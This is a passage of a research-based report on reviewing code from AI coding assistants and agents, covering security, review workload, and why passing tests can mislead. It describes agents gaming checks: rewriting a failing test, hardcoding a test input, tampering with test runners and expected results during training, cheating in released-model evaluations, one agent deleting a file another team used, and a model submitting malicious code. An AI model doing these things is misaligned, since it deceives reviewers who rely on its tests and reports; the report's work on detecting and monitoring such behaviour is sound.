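Developers often say that they can catch an assistant's mistakes. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, interviewed developers about their security practices and concerns. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, in *Insecure by design?*, cite these interviews as evidence that developers are highly confident that they can catch security flaws, and that their performance doesn't match this confidence. Interviews are good evidence of confidence, but to measure performance, researchers need to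 watch developers work or test them on known flaws.

A lab study by Yardim and colleagues recorded the screens of 21 computer science students as they worked on password storage with any assistant they liked. In interviews afterwards, 11 stressed the importance of checking an assistant's answers, but only two had checked every piece of code before using it. Some who distrusted the assistant's security advice still copied its code.

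The professionals in *From Preventive to Reactive* also described more caution than they showed. Several compared the assistant to a junior engineer whose work needs checking, and most rated their trust in it between 4 and 7 out of 10. They then did a coding task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least 12 of the 14 left security out of their first prompt, although they had just discussed it in an interview. One had said in the interview, "I become lazy with AI tools". Gemini 2.5 Pro was the newest model in any of these studies, but no group worked without it, so the sessions can't show whether it made people less careful.

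### Asking for security

Explicit instructions can make a large difference. In 2024, Yardim and colleagues gave a password-storage task to 80 freelancers in four groups of 20 and scored each solution from 0 to 7.

| Instruction | Stored passwords as plain text at first | Average first score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 |
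| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 |

Telling people to use AI improved security only when they were also told to store passwords securely. In the group that received both instructions, none of the 13 people who used AI stored passwords in plain text, compared with six of the seven who didn't use it. This comparison probably overstates the assistant's benefit, because people who ignored one instruction may have been more likely to ignore the other.

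Asking for secure storage after the work was finished also helped. The researchers asked everyone who had stored passwords in plain text to fix it, and 35 of the 41 submitted a new version. The average score in the group with no initial instructions rose from 1.3 to 5.2. Some of those who didn't resubmit believed the passwords were already safe because they had encoded them in Base64, a format that anyone can reverse.

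Programmers can also ask the assistant to check its own work. In the Copilot experiment, the researchers returned to 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". It corrected 13 of 14 insecure protocol settings and 42% of the missing server-name checks. In the Gmail task, it neither fixed nor mentioned three missing protections in the sign-in process, so a programmer who treated its answer as complete would have missed them.

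Warnings about bad suggestions are less reliable, as the earlier experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues with a rigged assistant showed.

### When the model writes safer code

The 2022 finding that an assistant makes code less secure came from an early Codex model and should not be applied to current models. The newer experiments found either no clear effect or a small improvement, but none compared people using a current coding agent with people working alone, so the effect today is unknown. The finding that people fail to recognise insecure code has held up better.

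A model's sound advice doesn't guarantee a secure program, because the programmer may discard the advice. One student in the lab study by Yardim and colleagues asked ChatGPT about password hashing and received secure code that used bcrypt. The student couldn't get the library to work and asked for a version that didn't use a library. ChatGPT then suggested unsalted SHA-256, which the student used. Another student was also advised to use bcrypt but adopted only the rest of the code and left the password unprotected.

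A safer model can reduce the number of insecure programs even if people become less careful. Suppose an assistant writes insecure code 40% of the time and programmers catch 30% of the flawed programs. Then 28% of programs remain insecure. If a better model writes insecure code only 10% of the time, and programmers relax and catch 10% of the flawed programs, 9% remain insecure. With the better model, programmers who always feel confident would also be right more often, but their confidence still wouldn't help them find the flawed programs.

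Current agents are not yet that safe on larger tasks, as the Endor Labs benchmark showed.

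## Reviewing a finished change from a coding agent

A coding agent hands over a whole change at once, usually with a tidy description and passing tests, and the reviewer has to decide whether to merge it. Agents now produce these changes faster than people can read them, so reviewers have to choose where to focus. At one company that researchers followed for over two years, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell by almost half.

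### An order of work

A sensible order is to read the request, check the scope, read the tests, read the riskiest files, run the change and then decide. None of the studies described here tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for some steps is only indirect.

Suppose a website crashes when someone opens the profile of a user who doesn't exist, and a developer asks an agent to show a "not found" page instead. The agent makes the change described earlier to `find_user`, which now returns `None` for an unknown name instead of raising an error. It also updates the profile page, edits two test files and reformats an unrelated file.

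The reviewer starts with the request rather than the agent's description of the change, which can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. A reviewer who hasn't seen the request can't recognise a misread requirement. Of the 14 participants who used the prompt in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, seven read it as documentation to learn what the code was for, five treated it as a requirement to check the code against, and two did both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between prompt and code, and some noticed mismatches and asked what the author had intended. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also say code is harder and more draining to review when they can't find out why it was written the way it was.

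Next, the reviewer compares the list of changed files with what the request needs. The request was about one page, but the whole site uses `find_user`, so a change to that file is suspicious. The reformatting should go into a separate pull request. Smaller changes are probably easier to review, as Basili and Selby's results suggested, but changes may be getting larger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median pull request at one company grew from 35 lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026.

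The tests come next, and edits to existing tests matter most. Here the agent removed the lines marked with a minus and added the one marked with a plus:

```diff
 def test_unknown_name():
-    with pytest.raises(KeyError):
-        find_user("nobody")
+    assert find_user("nobody") is None
```

The old test checked behaviour of `find_user` that the rest of the site could rely on. The new code changed that behaviour and the test failed, so the agent rewrote the test. The test suite now passes only because it no longer checks the old behaviour.

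Reading the tests early shows the reviewer what to look for in the code, but it can't replace reading the code. In one eye-tracking study mentioned earlier, reviewers who believed that a machine wrote a change looked more at the tests and less at the code. This is risky when the same agent wrote both. A maintainer may also have good reasons to reject a change that passes every test.

The reviewer then reads the riskiest files while still fresh. These include code that handles logins, permissions, payments or outside input, and anything that many other files use. The evidence for this step is mostly about fatigue. One developer in *3100 Opinions* found a few hours of reading AI-generated code more tiring than twice as long spent writing code. In the example, the reviewer starts with `find_user` and searches for every place that calls it, including files the agent didn't touch. Visitors to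 this site prove their identity through another service, and one of the untouched files decides whom to let in:

```python
def may_enter(name):
    try:
        user = find_user(name)
    except KeyError:
        return False
    return user not in banned_users
```

This function used to deny access to unknown users because `find_user` raised an error. Now `find_user` returns `None`, which isn't on the list of banned users, so the function grants them access.

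Running the change can confirm the suspicion. The reviewer opens a missing profile, which works, and then signs in as a non-member, which should fail but also works. In the classic experiments, reading and testing each missed a large share of the bugs, so it is worth doing both. The reviewer should run unfamiliar code on an isolated machine without passwords or customer data. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. Reviewers therefore shouldn't assume that every fault in an agent's change is accidental.

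Finally, the reviewer decides whether to approve the change. In this case they should ask the agent to restore `find_user` and its test, and to catch the error in the profile page. Such requests are normal. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that 45% of 475 merged agent pull requests changed between submission and merging, and bug fixes were the most common kind of revision. Reviewers should also refuse to approve any part they can't explain, however professional it looks. According to *3100 Opinions*, developers find that they pay less attention when code looks polished.

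### What a "written by AI" label does

Some reviewers spend longer on code when a label says a model wrote it, but there is little evidence that they find more bugs as a result. The experiment by Khojah and colleagues did not count the bugs found. In it, the label added time mainly on passages that were already slow to read, including about 15 seconds on one 25-line passage, and made little difference to the time spent on simple code. Many participants said they read labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not show this.

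The label also changed what 12 of the 32 participants looked for. Those who trusted models concentrated on style and consistency, while those who distrusted them checked the logic. A test manager in the first group expected more logical errors from people than from models. Concentrating on style makes sense only if that expectation is right, and the faults in the `find_user` change are all logical. The best evidence that a label helps is still the small experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which people who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed more of its bugs.

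Labels can also change which code people prefer. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, recruited 125 people, mostly master's students, and analysed the answers of 93. Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities in Java projects, one of them the prefix mistake from the `/safedir` example, and chose between two patches for each, one by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then falsely told participants that a person had written one patch and a model the other, and let them choose again.

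| Participants | Switched when told a person wrote their choice | Switched when told a model wrote their choice |
|---|---|---|
| 79 students | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) |
| 14 professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| All | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The students were clearly biased against patches attributed to a model. The professionals showed no sign of this bias, though with only 28 choices in each column, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. The researchers had checked that every patch worked and removed the vulnerability, so the results reflect participants' taste and trust and don't measure their skill at finding flaws.

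When explaining the first choice, students mentioned security in 49% of their answers and professionals in 27%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted, because they knew the patches had passed their tests.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. A note with each piece stated whether its author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, but they rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the note described its author as junior.

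Familiarity with AI probably explains much of the disagreement. Almost 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but reviewers who used AI themselves showed almost no bias. Some participants in the Microsoft study may not have noticed the note about AI use. The note also described a person using a tool, so the study doesn't show how engineers would treat a change from an autonomous agent.

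Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the paper reports ratings and comment counts, not how many bugs participants found. Some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

An AI label becomes less useful as agents write more of the code, because reviewers can't use it to decide where to look when nearly every pull request has one. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company studied by He and colleagues had an AI label.

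### More changes than people can read

In June 2025, that company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by adding automated review.

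| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. By a rough calculation, for every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a reviewer's written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

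Reviewers still scrutinized the agents' work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. Those with an AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Across the whole company, however, reviewers scrutinized changes less than before.

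*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from an engineering analytics company to compare firms before and after they adopted AI tools. In the August version, which covered 718 firms, coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, with no significant rise in finished tasks. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

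*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November update, which covers 655 firms. After firms adopted agents, the time from submission to approval rose by 56%. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each grew by nearly 60%, and comments per change rose by 39%. The economists estimate that firms moved effort from writing code to reviewing it, with coding labour down 23% and review labour up 43%. Pull requests rose by 36% and finished tasks by about 14%, though the result for finished tasks is borderline.

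The typical firm therefore seems to have reviewed changes more slowly and commented on them more, while the company with the doubling target approved more of them without comment. The target may have contributed, since it rewarded merging, and the company also began to approve some changes automatically. The two studies also count different things. Most of the 655 firms use automated reviewers, which may have written some of the extra comments, although people still write most comments.

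Firms can't easily shorten the delay by hiring more reviewers. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 83% of reviews. A new reviewer would be less likely to know that `may_enter` depends on an error from `find_user`.

Review is one of several steps where the gains from faster coding shrink. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Completion tools and agents together increased commits, which are saved changes to code, by 180%, but increased projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the smaller gains in projects and releases to human bottlenecks, which include reviewing, testing and polishing a product. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, they did not estimate the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't publish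 a release themselves.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from these findings.

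### What happens to agents' pull requests in open source

Public projects show how people treat agents' changes outside a single company, but the records contain only what reviewers wrote or clicked. In those records, a maintainer who reads a change carefully and merges it without commenting looks the same as one who merges it without reading it.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. This sounds alarming, but people's own pull requests often go unreviewed too. The fairest comparison uses projects that received both kinds:

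| | From agents | From people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Review by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Review by people only | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows are shares of all pull requests, calculated from the paper's counts. People took part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as those written by people, but usually alongside an automated reviewer. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. A reviewer might give such an instruction after reading carefully, or might just be passing on an error message.

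*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79% of 364 merged agent pull requests, checked manually, showed no round of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. People had visibly stepped in on 29 of 49 changes from Copilot, but on only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Some Codex users may have corrected the work before opening the pull request, which would leave no public trace.

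Who submits a change may also affect whether anyone reviews it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people prepared pull requests with AI, projects closed most of them without an explicit review. Only 1.3% of pull requests from AI alone closed without any comment or review. Maintainers may assume that a human submitter has already checked the code, and the researchers also suggest that many of the human-submitted changes were easy.

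Maintainers reject agents' pull requests somewhat more often than human ones. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), projects merged 76.8% of closed agent pull requests and 82.8% of human ones. A maintainer may reject a change without finding a bug, for example because they don't want the feature or have fixed the problem another way. The evidence is mixed on whether AI-generated code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review, but He and colleagues found no increase in rounds at their company.

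### Whether quality has fallen

The two large company studies found no clear decline in the quality of merged code. In the November update by Chen and Stratton, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests per developer that undid an earlier change rose to about 1.4 times its previous level, but the total number of pull requests rose faster, so the share that were reversals fell slightly. Developers there were no more likely to follow a merged AI change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

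Other studies give reasons for concern. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a static analysis tool on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems it flagged concerned maintainability. Fewer were likely bugs, but those were often severe. They conclude that merging is not a reliable sign of quality, though their figures don't show whether human fixes would have done better. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code. When they do, it is more often to correct a mistake than to adapt the code to a new need.

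Evidence about maintenance is also divided. An earlier study linked the code editor Cursor to a long-term rise in code complexity, but in a controlled experiment, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Both are cited by He and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Cursor study.

These findings could all be true, because they measure quality at different points. Chen and Stratton found that more changes needed revision before merging, which suggests that agents submit worse code. Bug reports can still stay flat if reviewers catch the additional faults, which is how Woodruff interprets the longer reviews. That explanation fits the company with the doubling target less well, because people there commented on a much smaller share of changes, yet reversals did not rise as a share of pull requests. Its automated reviewers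 may have caught the faults, the agents' code may have been good enough to need less review, or the faults may still be there, undetected.

Bug reports and reversals include only faults that somebody has noticed. Woodruff points out that the firms in the larger study pay for engineering analytics, so they may be unusually disciplined, and that their bug reports don't measure outages. One engineer the economists interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the company required senior approval for all such code. Vulnerabilities are even less likely to appear in these figures. If the reviewer had approved the `find_user` change, strangers could have got in without members noticing anything wrong, and probably nobody would have filed a bug report.

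## What a passing test suite shows and what it misses

Coding agents usually run a project's tests before handing over a change, so the reviewer often sees a list of passed tests before reading any code. Passing is useful evidence that the code works, but weaker than it looks. Researchers wrote stronger tests for a well-known benchmark of coding agents, and about a fifth of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed patches that had passed tests and would have turned down roughly half, some because of bugs and others because of style.

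### What a test establishes

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. A pass shows that the code produced the expected result for that input on that machine. The code may still fail on other inputs, and if the expected result is wrong, only incorrect code can pass.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests and "correct" if it makes the software do what it is supposed to do. Whether a patch is judged plausible can depend on the software used to run the tests. They describe an earlier study in which Qi and colleagues reran the patches from an automatic repair system and found that some did not produce the intended results. One of the programs under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched version had been used in checking its own test results.

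A passing test suite can easily miss a fault that affects few inputs. Suppose a fault appears on one input in 1,000, and a suite tries 50 inputs chosen at random. Each input has a 99.9% chance of missing the fault, so the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 95%. In general, if a fault affects a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

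| Inputs that trigger the fault | Chance that 50 random tests miss it | Random tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | more than 99.99% | about 3 million |

A fault that affects one input in 1,000 would occur about 100 times a day on a website that handles 100,000 daily requests.

Programmers don't choose test inputs at random. A good choice, such as the one-element list in Basili and Selby's experiment, can do far better than these figures. But programmers can't choose an input for a fault they haven't thought of, and attackers deliberately look for such inputs.

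### An ordinary test suite for /safedir

The flawed `open_safe` function from the beginning of the report passes a test suite that many reviewers would find reasonable. Suppose the test machine has a file `/safedir/notes.txt` that contains the word "hello".

```python
def test_opens_permitted_file():
    assert open_safe("/safedir/notes.txt").read() == "hello"

def test_refuses_outside_file():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
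        open_safe("/etc/passwd")

def test_refuses_dots():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        open_safe("/safedir/../etc/passwd")
```

All three tests pass. Together they run every line of the function and trigger both outcomes of its check, so a tool that measures coverage, the share of the code that tests run, would report 100%. Coverage only shows that a line ran. As Wu and colleagues point out, a test can run a faulty line without checking the behaviour the fault affects.

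One more test exposes the first hole:

```python
def test_refuses_neighbour():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        open_safe("/safedir-old/secrets")
```

The flawed function opens this file instead of raising the expected error, so the test fails. The test takes a minute to write, but anyone who thinks to check the neighbouring directory has already found the bug.

This test can also reject correct code. The repaired function raises a different error, `FileNotFoundError`, when a path doesn't exist. If nobody has created `/safedir-old/secrets` on the test machine, the repaired function fails the test, even though it would never open a forbidden file. A test that required the exact message "outside /safedir" would also reject a safe function with a differently worded message.

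### How stronger tests change the verdict

Researchers have known for some years that the tests in coding benchmarks accept wrong answers. In 2023 Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which extended HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short Python problems. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus added 80 times as many tests and showed that the original ones were insufficient.

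Attention has since moved to SWE-bench, which uses real problem reports, called issues, from open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project as it was before the fix, and writes a patch. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that OpenAI selected for quality.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench judges a patch by running only the test files that the original fix changed. Those files probably concern the issue, but a patch can break something that other files test. In the `find_user` example, the tests for the profile page could pass while the login check let strangers in. A team that runs its whole test suite avoids part of this problem, as long as the suite includes a test for the login check.

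Yu and colleagues used a model to strengthen the tests. The model first wrote tests for code that the human fix affected but the existing tests didn't run. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041, from 30 leading agents). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

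An earlier project, UTBoost, strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks, compared with 251 this time. The number of known wrong patches therefore depends heavily on how hard people have looked for them, and more probably remain.

One task asked for a change in how Django, the web framework, passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. Twenty-five patches did essentially this:

```python
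env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd
```

The code works with the password in the original test, `'secret'`. But if a settings file gives the password as a number, such as 12345, Python raises an error because environment variables must be text. The human fix converts the password with `str(passwd)`, and the new test checks this conversion.

Some of these rejections are debatable. The request, as the paper summarises it, didn't mention numeric passwords, and a maintainer could reasonably say that a password should be text. The researchers tried to remove tests that only the human fix could pass, for instance by loosening checks on exact error messages. They also had three models vote on whether each variation of the human fix behaved the same way, but models can get this wrong. The true share of faulty patches could therefore be below 20% if some tests are unfair,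 or above it if the new tests still miss some faults.

Tests that are too strict are also a serious problem in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with investigator agents judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while software engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

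Some tests enforced details that the request never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. Some requests omitted requirements that the tests checked, or pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solves every sound task. Tests that check too little would explain some of those passes. Models may also have memorised some of the original fixes, a problem OpenAI had already found in SWE-bench Verified.

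A failed test does not prove that the code has a bug. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed from the developers' own fixes, some by changing different places in the code. When a test fails, a reviewer should check whether the test requires only what was requested or one particular way of doing it.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified would satisfy the projects' maintainers. It recruited two active maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one of pytest (a testing tool). The four reviewed 296 pull requests from agents, covering 95 issues. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being GPT-5 and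 Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The maintainers decided whether to accept each pull request or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the code, though they may sometimes have guessed.

Reviewers' decisions depend partly on judgment, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches, and METR divided each model's score by this baseline. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

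Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests, even after their scores were adjusted. On average, the adjusted maintainer scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap is about 35 points.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so these differences may partly reflect how strict each maintainer was. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human code could easily be ten points higher or lower, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

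Maintainers rejected patches for several reasons, so the gap is not a bug rate. Some patches failed to fix the problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Better tests could have caught both kinds of failure. Other patches worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards. Suppose an agent copies 40 lines from another file when it could have called the existing function. The program behaves correctly, so no functional test will fail. But if someone later fixes a bug in one copy, the other will still have it.

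The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly solve the problem. Claude 4 Opus had fewer test failures and more patches whose main fault was poor code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved that quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models. The 20% from Yu and colleagues is a better guide to how often passing code misbehaves, because their tests checked only behaviour.

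METR stresses that the agents had one attempt and couldn't revise their work, whereas people normally respond to review comments. The results therefore don't show that agents are incapable of writing patches that maintainers would accept. In ordinary use, an agent could fix many of these problems after one round of comments, and better instructions might have prevented some of them.

The reviews also differed from normal work because maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and the issues were old. The patches were small (the average human fix changed about 17 lines), so the results may not apply to large changes. METR found some evidence that scores from maintainers were improving more slowly than scores from tests, but the difference was not statistically significant among the leading models of their time.

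Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. This contrasts with OpenAI's findings for SWE-Bench Pro, perhaps because people had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. However, METR's sample was small and not random.

### Code written to pass the tests

Tests become weaker evidence when an agent keeps working until they pass, even if it is not trying to cheat. Suppose that on a set of hard tasks, 10% of an agent's attempts are right, 5% are wrong but pass the tests, and 85% fail. If the agent makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks, it will deliver about five wrong patches that pass. If it retries each task until something passes, it will deliver about 33, because a third of the attempts that pass are wrong. About 28 of those 33 tasks would have visibly failed if the agent had stopped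 after one attempt.

An agent can also write code that handles only the tests. The earlier `tuple_to_int` function was supposed to turn `(4, 56)` into 456 but returned 96. If a test checks that input, this version passes:

```python
def tuple_to_int(numbers):
    if numbers == (4, 56):
        return 456
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result = result * 10 + n
    return result
```

The function is still wrong for `(4, 57)`. A reader can spot the special case immediately, though in a long change it may look like a legitimate exception.

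The agent can also edit the test, as it did in the `find_user` example. And if the same model writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. A model that misread the request for `tuple_to_int` might write this:

```python
def test_larger_numbers():
    assert tuple_to_int((4, 56)) == 96
```

A test can pass on faulty code if its expected result contains the same mistake. Wu and colleagues warn that generated tests can share the misreading that led to a faulty patch, even when they cover new behaviour.

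*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, shows how common such shortcuts can become in training. The team used tests to reward its Qwen-Turbo model for fixing bugs, and an automated reviewer examined what the model did in each run. The table lists some of the behaviours the reviewer found.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
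| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The pass rate over all runs was 60.0%. The team attributes the low pass rates in the first four rows to the loopholes it had already closed, for example by removing later changes from the project's history. Another possible reason is that the model took these shortcuts when it was stuck on a hard task. Retrieving the solution still helped the model pass. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such retrieval "solution contamination" when it happens in an evaluation.

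The Qwen team then added a monitor that reviewed each run and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model passed with a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more.

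The team used the same monitoring approach in training and in measuring the result, so any shortcut it failed to detect would count as legitimate work. The team therefore updated its list of suspicious patterns during training.

Released models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table adds figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

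| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures suggest that a reviewer should be much more suspicious of passing tests from some models than from others, although they are not rates of cheating on code tests. In one scenario, for example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using.

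Instructions and teammates' work also affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. A team whose agents share a record of past work should therefore probably remove rejected cheats from it.

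A reviewer can keep a few tests that the agent never sees and run them only on the finished change. The reviewer can also run the agent's new tests on the old code, where at least one should fail if the change fixes a bug. This second check catches tests that pass whatever the code does, but it can't catch tests that expect the wrong result. To find those, the reviewer still has to work out some of the correct results independently.

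### Tests that generate their own inputs

A programmer who writes tests by hand has to think of each input. In property-based testing, the programmer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates the inputs. For `open_safe`, the rule is that any file it opens must really be inside `/safedir`.

Suppose the test machine has the neighbouring directory `/safedir-old`, with a file called `secrets`, and a link from `/safedir/reports` to `/etc`. This test builds random paths from eight names:

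```python
NAMES = ["safedir", "safedir-old", "reports", "notes.txt",
         "secrets", "etc", "passwd", ".."]

def test_never_leaves_safedir():
    for _ in range(1000):
        path = "/" + "/".join(random.choices(NAMES, k=3))
        try:
            file = open_safe(path)
        except OSError:
            continue    # refused, or no such file
        assert os.path.realpath(file.name).startswith("/safedir/")
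```

The flawed function mishandles two of the 512 possible paths: `/safedir/reports/passwd`, which follows the link, and `/../safedir-old/secrets`, which leads to the neighbouring directory. The test has about a 98% chance of trying at least one of them in 1,000 attempts, but only a 32% chance in 100. With so few possible paths, it would be simpler to try them all.

The programmer no longer has to think of the exact path that breaks the function, but still has to supply useful names and create the link. Completely random text would almost never work. If each character were equally likely to be any of the 95 printable ones on a standard English keyboard, only about one string in 6.6 quadrillion would begin with `/safedir`.

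When an agent rewrites existing code, the old code's behaviour can supply the expected results. In differential testing, a program runs both versions on the same inputs and reports any difference. Running the old and new `find_user` on an unknown name would reveal the change that opened the login check. A difference may be a bug or a change the request called for. Wu and colleagues recommend investigating the difference when the requirements are unclear.

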